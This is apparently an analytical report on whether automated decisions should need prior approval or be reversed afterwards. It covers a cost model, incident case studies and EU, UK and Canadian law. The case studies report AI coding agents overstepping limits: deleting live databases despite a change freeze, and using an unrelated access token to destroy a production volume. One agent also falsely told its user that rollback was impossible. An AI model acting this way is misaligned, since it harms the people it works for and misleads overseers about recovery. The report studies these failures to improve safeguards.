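| *c* | Cost of approving one decision | $0.50 |
| *a* | Share of errors that the approver catches | 0.6 |
| *m* | Cost of monitoring one decision | $0.03 |
| *d* | Share of errors that staff find and reverse in time | 0.5 |
| *r* | Share of the loss that a reversal recovers | 0.8 |
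| *k* | Cost of one reversal | $5 |

The expected cost per decision is then:

- approval: *c* + *p*(1 − *a*)*L*
- reversal: *m* + *p*[*L* − *d*(*rL* − *k*)]
- no control: *pL*

With approval, the company pays for every review and bears the loss from errors the approver misses. With reversal, it first bears the full loss from every error. Staff then reverse a share *d* of the errors, and each reversal recovers *rL* and costs *k*.

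In the example, approval costs $0.50 + $0.16 = $0.66 per refund, reversal costs $0.03 + $0.265 = $0.295, and no control costs $0.40. On 10,000 refunds a day, approval costs $6,600, reversal $2,950 and no control $4,000, so approving every refund costs more than having no control.

Larger losses favor approval. Setting the first two formulas equal and solving for *L* gives the loss above which approval is cheaper than reversal:

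*L* = (*c* − *m* − *pdk*) / (*p*(*a* − *dr*)) = $0.445 / 0.002 = $222.50

This holds only if *a* is greater than *dr*, meaning approvers prevent a larger share of the loss than reversal recovers. In the example, *dr* is 0.4, so if approvers catch less than 40% of errors, approval never becomes cheaper than reversal, however large the loss. Both Anthropic's testers and the tired clerk in the simulation are below 40%.

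The threshold is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the example | Approval is cheaper above |
|---|---|
| None | $222.50 |
| Approvers catch 45% of errors instead of 60% | $890 |
| Approvers catch 13.6% | Never |
| A reversal recovers 40% of the loss instead of 80% | $111.25 |
| 5% of decisions are wrong instead of 1% | $34.50 |

If nobody can reverse the decision at all, the alternative to approval is no control. Approval then pays for itself above *c*/(*pa*), or about $83.

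A company can also use both controls, at a cost of *c* + *m* + *p*(1 − *a*)[*L* − *d*(*rL* − *k*)]. In the example, using both is cheapest for losses above about $135. For a $1,000 refund, both together cost $2.94, compared with $4.50 for approval alone and $6.06 for reversal alone. The formula assumes that errors the approver misses are as easy to find later as any others. This is probably optimistic, since whatever fooled the approver may also fool a later reviewer.

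The model also treats errors as independent, but the retailer's wrong refunds all had the same cause. An approver who trusts printed labels misses them all, so for this error *a* is close to zero and approval costs $0.90 per refund. Errors with a shared cause can also arrive all at once, and a company that can afford $3,000 a day on average may not survive a single day that costs $1 million. The model also leaves out what customers lose by waiting, and it can't put a dollar value on harms that money doesn't repair.

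### Which decisions should proceed, wait or need approval?

The evidence and the model suggest the following division for the retailer:

| Decision | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| $40 refund with a warehouse scan | Proceeds at once | Errors are rare and cheap |
| $40 refund with only a printed label | Waits for the scan | Better evidence will arrive within two days |
| $1,000 refund | A clerk approves it, and monitoring continues | Using both controls costs least |
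| Free-text e-mail to a customer | Software checks each draft and passes doubtful ones to a person | Nobody can recall a disclosure |
| New refund rule | A manager approves it after a trial | One mistake affects thousands of refunds |

The case for waiting is clearest for the label-based refunds. The store issues 1,000 a day and 10% are wrong, so relying on reversal costs about $2.68 per refund. Holding the money until the parcel arrives would prevent nearly all of that loss, so the hold is worth it unless the delay costs the store more than about $2.65 per customer in lost goodwill. A clerk's approval would add little because the clerk would have no better evidence on the first day than the flow uses.

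Approving each e-mail before it is sent can save money even if reviewers miss most disclosures. In the earlier example, disclosures cost the store an average of $5 per e-mail. At 50 cents a review, approval is worthwhile if the reviewer catches more than 10% of them. But 2,000 e-mails a day would take 33 hours to read, and reviewers would probably miss more disclosures as the day went on. It makes sense for software to check every draft first and send only the ones it flags to a reviewer, even though the reviewer will then never see the disclosures the software misses.

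A serious problem with this division is that somebody must know in advance which decisions are reversible, and even Waghmare and Sufi's ratings often conflicted. A company can send every doubtful case to a person, but that lengthens the queue and may weaken the review of the cases that matter. It would do better to run recovery drills and require approval for the kinds of decisions it fails to recover from.

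Limits on single decisions are also easy to get around. An agent that needs approval for a $1,000 refund could unintentionally avoid the limit by paying five refunds of $200. All 300 of the wrong label-based refunds were far below any sensible limit. The limits therefore have to cover totals for each customer and each rule too.

A harder problem is that people may not review carefully even when the software seldom asks them to. The high rejection rate for plans is somewhat encouraging, but Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, when fatigue can't have been the main cause. Good review probably requires reducing the number of requests, but that clearly isn't enough. The retailer would have to plant known errors among the $1,000 refunds to find out whether its approvers catch them.

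The division also uses only the store's own losses. If the flow wrongly refuses a refund, the store loses nothing at first, and the customer bears both the harm and the work of complaining. The store could add customers' losses to *L*, which would be reasonable for a late $40 but not for a decision that leaves someone without a home or urgent medical treatment, because later compensation doesn't undo the harm done in the meantime. A person with enough time and evidence should make those decisions before they take effect, even where reversal is cheaper in the model, and in some cases the law requires it.

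## What happened when organisations had to reverse automated decisions?

The fictional retailer finds its mistake within three days and wants to correct it. Real organisations have sometimes known about an error almost at once but not how to undo it. Two government agencies kept charging people for years despite growing evidence of error.

| Case | Automated action | How long it ran | When the repair came |
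|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Deleted a customer's live database | Seconds | About a day later |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Deleted a live database | Nine seconds | Two days later |
| DataTalks.Club, 2026 | Deleted a database and the servers around it | One command | 24 hours later |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Traded shares that no customer had ordered | 45 minutes | Never, for most trades |
| Michigan, 2013–2015 | Accused benefit claimants of fraud | Almost two years | Refunds often two years later, compensation from 2024 |
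| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Charged Australians for debts without a legal basis | More than four years | Refunds from 2020, compensation until 2028 |

### Replit: an agent that was wrong about the undo function

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from the programming platform Replit. On the ninth day the agent deleted the live database, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent had received empty results from the database and ran destructive commands in response. The same database was used for development and live use, so the commands affected real business data.

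The agent admitted the deletion but falsely told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function didn't cover databases and that every earlier version was gone. Lemkin later reported that the rollback had worked, in a post reproduced by LatestLY. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, while a Replit spokesperson told IT Brew for *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the platform's saved checkpoints had reversed the mistake. Both accounts can be true if Lemkin had to start the rollback by hand.

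The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already contained the correct answer, listing database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, TechTarget reported. Replit then had the agent search the documentation before answering such questions, and promised to separate development databases from live ones.

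A dashboard that took its list of checkpoints directly from the storage system would have let Lemkin see what was recoverable without asking the agent that had caused the damage. The rollback discarded everything after the checkpoint, but Lemkin probably lost little because a freeze was in place.

### PocketOS: a 30-minute repair after two days

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) ran into a problem with login credentials during a routine task in PocketOS's test environment. On its own initiative, the agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems, to fix the problem. To do this, it used an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains.

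*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by the founder Jer Crane, describes how an AI agent deleted the volume holding the live database in nine seconds. The deletion also removed the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

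The newest copy Crane could access was three months old. When customers arrived on Saturday morning to pick up their cars, the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation e-mails and Stripe payment records.

Railway had another copy of the data because it keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site, whether or not a customer has set up any backups. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane confirmed this. The deletion had taken seconds, and nearly all of the two days went on finding out that the data could be restored and reaching someone who could do it.

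Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a volume deleted from Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. The agent used the programming interface, which also made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface and delayed the deletion of backups too. If both changes had been in place in April, Crane could probably have undone the deletion on Friday afternoon.

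Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full authority. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the screen for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. A customer who missed the choice would be in much the same position as if narrower tokens hadn't existed.

Restoring the database on Sunday couldn't undo Saturday's disruption to the rental companies. By then they had been running for a day on the three-month-old copy, and the work they had done on it also had to be protected. While they used the old copy, Stripe was still billing newer clients whose accounts didn't exist in it. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix, though Sunday's recovery must have shortened the job.

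### A deletion with a person watching

Two months earlier, a similar accident had happened under human supervision. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata by the owner of the data-course platform DataTalks.Club, recounts it hour by hour. Claude Code was helping to move a website using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud equipment according to a file describing what exists. The file was on the owner's old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing equipment and began to build duplicates. The owner noticed the long list of new equipment and stopped the process.

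The agent then began deleting the duplicates. When that proved awkward, it proposed having Terraform destroy them, since Terraform had created them. The owner thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. But the agent had meanwhile unpacked the old file, which described the live platform, so at about 11 p.m. on February 26 the command destroyed the platform's servers and two and a half years of coursework.

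Requiring approval first would not have prevented this, because the owner had in effect approved the action. The proposal was reasonable on the available evidence, which left out the key fact of which file Terraform was using. The refund clerk who sees only a printed label has the same problem.

Recovery again depended on a copy that the customer couldn't see. The event log of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, showed a nightly backup, but the list of backups was empty. The customer bought a higher level of support, which added about 10% to the monthly bill, and learned within 40 minutes that AWS still had a snapshot. AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

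The owner now runs every destructive command by hand. A program also restores each night's backup to a working database and queries it, which should reveal a broken backup within a day. This small, automatic recovery drill is cheap because the test database is switched off for the rest of the day.

Neither company had planned for the copy that saved it, and others have been less lucky. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had confused a live database with a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season from a production server.

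### Knight Capital: a rollback that spread the fault

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In the summer of 2012 it changed the software that sent its orders to the exchanges, so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program starting on August 1. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces what went wrong:

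1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. It reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.
2. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked.
3. On August 1, orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly, and the eighth started Power Peg.
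4. Power Peg had originally stopped once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight had moved the step that counted the shares and hadn't retested the function, so now it never stopped.

The software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight had installed the code in stages starting July 27, but the staged installation didn't protect it, presumably because no orders carried the flag until the program opened.

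From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails naming the fault as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The firm also had something close to a dashboard, a screen called PMON that displayed trades already made. After the market opened, senior staff watched a huge position build up on it. PMON raised no alarms and didn't show the limits, so viewers had to know them by heart. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Staff couldn't work out where the position came from because it was growing in an account that pooled trades from several sources.

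While the faulty server was still trading, the technology team tried to roll back to the previous software version by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg was still installed on those servers, and orders were still arriving with the flag set, so the seven servers began doing what the eighth had been doing. Going back to an old version is safe only if it can handle current inputs, and Power Peg had been harmless since 2003 only because nothing switched it on. Disconnecting the router first would have stopped the losses whatever their cause, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

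Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. Most of those trades stood. American exchanges cancel a trade as clearly erroneous mainly when its price is far from normal. The New York Stock Exchange canceled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight's main error was the number of trades rather than their prices, which moved by more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks. The people on the other side had also traded in good faith, and some would already have sold the shares on.

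So Knight had to compensate by making new trades to close the positions. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

A better screen would have saved some of that money, and an automatic limit would have saved nearly all of it. The account had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to any automatic control. At their average rate of growth, Knight's positions would have passed $2 million in about a second, too quickly for anyone to read the number on a screen. Nobody could have approved 4 million trades one by one either. The SEC suggested the much smaller step of having a second person check the installation, which would have meant approving the change rather than each trade.

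Knight had suffered a smaller loss ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send out wrong orders.

### Michigan: thousands of false fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with employers' records and sent a questionnaire when the two didn't match. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. If no answer came in time, the system could record a finding of fraud without any employee reviewing the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

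Claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem through appeals and a federal lawsuit, and the agency stopped the fully automated findings in late summer 2015. A later state review found that about 85% of some 40,000 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of roughly 22,600 findings in which employees had played some part. Employee involvement therefore didn't reliably prevent false accusations, though the gap between the two rates doesn't measure the benefit of human review because the groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

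Michigan refunded about $21 million, often two years or more after taking the money. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could also sue for damages, and the state agreed to a further $20 million settlement, which a court gave final approval in 2024. By then some of the people the state had accused had gone bankrupt or lost their homes.

An operator with a decision record for each finding could have spotted this. Within months, the share of findings that claimants never answered, or the share overturned on appeal, would have been a strong sign of the problem. But someone at the agency would have had to treat a rising number of fraud findings as a possible fault, even though the system was built to produce them.

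### Robodebt: years of ignored warnings

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. It used tax office records of a person's annual income, spread that income evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported every two weeks while receiving benefits.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. The annual total is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, and the person appears to have hidden that amount in each fortnight on benefits. In such cases, the department asked for an explanation. People who couldn't supply enough information received a debt, which the government collected from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

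The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. These totals come from the judgment approving the latest settlement, Beach (2026), *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, had twice faced demands over a debt of more than A$14,000, according to Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

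The government had early warning that the scheme might be unlawful. In late 2014, before it began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A Royal Commission later found that the proposal sent to the Cabinet omitted averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income wouldn't change. After the launch, an administrative tribunal repeatedly rejected debts calculated by averaging. In Beach's view, the lack of a legal basis was clear by 2017 at the latest, but the scheme ran for another two and a half years.

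Showing those tribunal decisions on a dashboard might not have changed anything. The people with the authority to stop the scheme had counted on it for most of a A$1.7 billion saving over five years, and stopping it meant admitting that the government had taken money unlawfully. The scheme ended in the month the class action began. For errors of this kind, the power to stop an automated system is more useful in the hands of someone who doesn't benefit from its decisions, such as a court.

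The repair has taken far longer than the scheme itself:

- **2020:** The government agreed to repay the wrongly raised debts with interest, as LSJ recounts. Someone who paid in 2015 had waited about five years.
- **2021–2022:** A court approved about A$112 million more, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the money went out in 2022.
- **2023–2024:** The Royal Commission published its report, and its inquiry brought thousands of new documents to light. Two members of the class action used them to challenge the settlement as too low.
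- **June 23, 2026:** The Federal Court set the 2021 approval aside and accepted a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. Recipients keep the earlier payments.
- **2027–2028:** The administrator expects to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and to finish the individually assessed ones by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

About 125,000 people have registered. After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the lawsuit, the compensation averages roughly A$3,500 per registered person, though some may not be eligible. Most will choose between a fixed A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which can pay much more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness caused by a debt.

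Good decision records would have made the settlement easier to administer. The administrator can't simply refund everyone, because the department later recalculated some debts from real income figures and found that some people owed as much as they had paid. Others had supplied their own figures at the start, so their debts were never based on averaging. The settlement therefore sorts people into categories by how the department calculated each debt and how much it collected. Administration is expected to cost about A$57 million, or some A$455 per registered person, which is a lot to spend on reversing decisions that software made cheaply. Much of that cost would remain even with perfect records, because someone still has to assess the evidence of illness and lost income.

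The court found many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt, and the new settlement covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died in this way. Beach called the suffering "immeasurable and ongoing" and thought no sum of money would be adequate.

### Why quiet reversals stay out of sight

All of these cases became public because somebody lost a lot, complained loudly or went to court. Crane's post, for example, drew more than 6.8 million views. A Railway customer who mistakenly deletes a volume from the dashboard and clicks "undo" the next morning has little reason to post about it, and a bank that refunds a wrong fee to 500 customers probably tells only those customers.

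Reports of routine use occasionally appear. A consultant told IT Brew that a cleaning company holds an agent's new records in a temporary store, where an employee can undo an overwrite, but gave no figures on how often this happens or how well it works. Failures can also stay hidden, for instance when a company settles privately. Counting public cases therefore can't show how often reversal succeeds.

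Early reports can also overstate the damage. Lemkin and Crane both first announced losses that seemed permanent, Lemkin based on the agent's report and Crane because the backups appeared to be gone. Both recovered their data within days. A list of incidents compiled from first posts would wrongly count both losses as permanent. A company can get a more accurate picture from its own log of reversals if staff also record trivial and failed ones.

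## Does the law accept reversal after the fact?

The law accepts later reversal for most small decisions, including nearly all of the retailer's refunds. For serious decisions, such as those on loans and benefits, it depends on the country and sometimes on the kind of data. Four sets of rules illustrate the differences: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's AI Act, the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds federal departments.

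| Rules | Before a serious decision takes effect | Afterwards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Full automation only if a contract, a law or the person's consent allows it | Human intervention and a right to contest | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems need built-in means of human oversight | Overseers must be able to override or reverse an output | Applies to credit assessment from December 2, 2027 |
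| UK Act | Full automation generally allowed, with limits for sensitive data | Information, human intervention and a right to contest | Rules on automated decisions in force since February 5, 2026 |
| Canadian directive | Impact assessment, and at the two higher levels a person decides | Explanation and recourse | In force, last amended June 24, 2025 |

### The European Union

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

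Where an exception applies, a fully automated decision can take effect first, and a person has to review it only on request. Cost is not an exception, so a company can't automate a serious decision merely because correcting mistakes later is cheaper than preventing them.

Adding an employee who approves the result without scrutiny doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22 either. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it, even though the lender formally made the final choice.

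Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard, override or reverse their outputs, and stop them. It doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anybody acts on it.

The power to "reverse" an output doesn't necessarily include the power to undo its effects. If a credit system's output is a score, an overseer can raise it from 480 to 620 in a second, but that won't recover a house the applicant lost after the bank sent its refusal last week.

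Article 14 also doesn't apply to credit systems yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date for all listed stand-alone high-risk uses.

The amendment doesn't change the GDPR. Its full title, quoted in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), names only the AI Act and two other regulations, on aviation and machinery. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the amendment is part of a wider package the European Commission published in November 2025. Another part of that package would change Article 22, so a company that relies on the contract exception should follow that proposal.

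### The United Kingdom

Until this year the UK had nearly the same rule as the EU. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* (2025) describes that rule as largely a prohibition. The 2025 Act replaced a general ban with narrow exceptions with a more permissive system built on safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The change doesn't apply to decisions made before February 5, 2026.

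An organization that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must now inform the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. All of this can happen after the decision. The Act sets no deadline for the human review, though ministers can add one by regulation.

Full automation remains restricted when the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The organization then needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that calls for the decision.

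How much human involvement counts as "meaningful" is still partly open. Ministers can define it for particular cases, and the UK's data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance on March 31, 2026. The Act sets a different test for the intelligence services, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if no human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An override button that nobody ever pressed might provide that opportunity, but it probably wouldn't count as meaningful involvement at a bank.

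In one area, policing, an organization's own later review can replace a person's rights. Police forces may withhold notice of a decision and the right to contest it if, for example, telling a suspect would harm an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This is much more demanding than a typical dashboard, because somebody has to reconsider every such decision instead of a sample.

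### Canada

Canada's directive links human involvement to reversibility. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that only assist an official, so a department can't avoid it by having someone sign off on the software's output.

A questionnaire places each system on one of four levels. The R0 to R4 classes rate single tool calls, whereas these levels rate a whole system by its effects on people. The 2023 text describes them as follows:

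| Level | Typical effects | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | Software alone |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | Software alone |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen transparency, testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the division between the lower and higher levels. It added that people can override decisions at every level, and that departments must document complaints, unexpected effects and overrides and use these records to correct problems. A department would need something like a rollback dashboard to do that well. *Responsible AI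 in the Canadian public sector*, by Button, a software firm that advises governments, confirms that human intervention becomes mandatory only at Level III, and gives June 24, 2026 as the deadline for older systems to comply.

Reversibility has less weight in the score than the table suggests. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the 20 questions about impact, which include reversibility and duration, are worth at most 52 of 169 points. A system with the maximum on all 20 and no other points would score 31%, which is Level II. A real system with effects this serious would probably get points elsewhere too, such as for using personal data, but an irreversible effect doesn't by itself guarantee that a person makes the decision.

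Safeguards can also lower a system's level. If a department's planned safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the department deducts 15% from the system's risk score. A system at 56% then drops to 48%, which moves it from Level III to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Audit trails and an appeal process count as safeguards, so planning for good recovery can help a department avoid prior approval.

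Departments score their own systems, and Button notes that no independent body enforces the directive. A department that counts on savings from automation, as the Australian government did with Robodebt, has a reason to choose milder answers.

The Government of Canada has separate, non-binding advice for AI agents. Its *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* makes "recoverability" one of two principles and calls for logs that the agent can't change, a stop switch outside the agent, and a legal review to identify uses that are inappropriate because nobody can fully undo their effects. In a hypothetical example, an agent meant only to draft replies starts closing support tickets. The software pauses it, and employees reopen the tickets using a step they tested beforehand.

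The guide nevertheless recommends a human check before an agent sends, approves, spends or updates anything, unless the impact is demonstrably low and the action is "trivially reversible". A $40 refund has a low impact, but recovering the money from a customer who has closed a card is not trivial. A department that followed the guide would therefore have someone confirm refunds that the retailer can sensibly pay immediately.

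### Does an override button provide oversight?

All these rules depend at some point on a person who can reject a decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, examined how this works in practice in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The paper collects cases in which human oversight was mostly nominal, but it doesn't interpret the law.

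The Polish employment service is the clearest example of an override that was available but hard to use. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and the screen made it hard to judge whether the result fit the person. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, even though the system allowed them, because they feared questions from their superiors.

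The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues (2024). The operator needs:

- a means of intervening,
- the information to judge a decision,
- the authority to override it, and
- intentions that fit the role, such as wanting the decisions to be fair.

A rollback dashboard can give its operator the means to reverse decisions and, if it is well designed, most of the information the operator needs. The employer has to provide the authority, and the right intentions are even harder to ensure. The EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's research center in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A dashboard operator employed by a lender is in the same position.

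More information doesn't always help. In an experiment with 220 clinicians that the EDPS also cites, the clinicians chose the right treatment less often when they received wrong recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations. A dashboard that explains each refusal in one simple sentence could mislead its operators in the same way.

The paper is good evidence that a right to override can be worthless, but it can't show how often this happens, because it selected cases where oversight failed. It also concentrates on oversight before an output takes effect. An operator at a dashboard has days instead of minutes to review a decision and often sees how it turned out, which removes part of the difficulty the Polish advisers faced. The extra time and information don't help if a manager forbids overrides, since the same manager can forbid reversals.

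### Why a dashboard doesn't replace an appeal

Suppose the retailer's software refuses a refund for a coat because it has classified the coat as worn. The customer has a photo showing that the mark was already there on delivery. On the dashboard the case looks correct, with a sensible rule, a picture of a stained coat and a refusal that follows from both. The only person who knows about the mistake is the customer, who needs three things to get it corrected:

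- **Notice** that the store has refused, and that software made the decision.
- **Reasons** that are specific enough to answer. "The coat was worn" tells the customer to send the photo, while "not eligible" doesn't.
- **An appeal** to somebody who will look at the photo and can change the result.

The dashboard provides none of these because it faces the other way:

| | Operator's power to reverse | Person's right to contest |
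|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The company, if it chooses to | The affected person |
| What counts as an error | Usually a departure from the company's policy | Also a policy that is itself unfair or unlawful |
| Evidence | The company's records | Also whatever the person knows |
| Cases corrected | Hundreds at once | Usually one |

The last row shows why a company needs both. Few people appeal, and a successful appeal corrects one decision but leaves the rule in place, as happened in the Robodebt tribunal cases. When an appeal succeeds, the operator should search its records for other decisions with the same flaw, including decisions about people who never complained.

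A reversal can also create a new need for notice and appeal. When the retailer takes back 100 refunds, it makes 100 new decisions against customers, some of whom may have good reasons to keep the money. For larger sums, the law may treat the reversal itself as an automated decision. If an official selects 5,000 benefit payments on a dashboard and clicks "recover" without looking at any of them, it is hard to argue that a human was meaningfully involved in each decision.

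### A refused refund and a refused loan

The special rules mostly don't apply to the $40 coat. Refusing a refund that small is unlikely to affect anyone as significantly as Article 22 or the UK Act requires. But a customer could argue that refusing a refund guaranteed by consumer law has a legal effect, so those two laws might still apply. Refunds are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Canadian directive doesn't cover shops. The retailer may therefore let software refuse refunds and correct errors later, though ordinary consumer law still applies. Offering an appeal is sensible because the store has few other ways to discover wrong refusals.

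A Canadian federal department could probably let software refuse to return a $40 fee, since the effects are small and reversible, but it would have to explain how the system works and tell the person how to challenge the result. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* (Macdonald, 2025) lists recourse among the directive's general duties, alongside assessment and transparency.

A refused loan is a different matter:

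- **EU:** The GDPR's own introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. The lender needs one of the three exceptions, and then has to offer human intervention and a way to contest. From December 2027 its credit-assessment system must also meet Article 14.
- **UK:** The lender may refuse automatically if it uses no sensitive data, and must provide the four safeguards. Since June 19, 2026 there has also been a statutory procedure for data protection complaints, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.
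- **Canada:** The directive doesn't apply to a private bank. In a federal loan program at Level III or IV, an official has to make the final decision. At Level II software may refuse, but the applicant must receive an explanation of that particular refusal.

A lender can meet these duties and still leave most of its errors in place. Suppose it refuses 400 applications a day, 20 of them wrongly, and 2% of the refused applicants contest. Its staff then review eight cases instead of 400, which is why the right to contest takes so much less work than prior approval. But even if all eight were wrongly refused, the other 12 wrong refusals stand unless the lender also samples uncontested refusals.

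Even applicants who win may not recover everything. A right to contest can lead to a new decision, but it doesn't oblige the lender to compensate the applicant for the time in between. The GDPR provides damages only for a breach of its rules, and an honest mistake in a lawful process may not be a breach.
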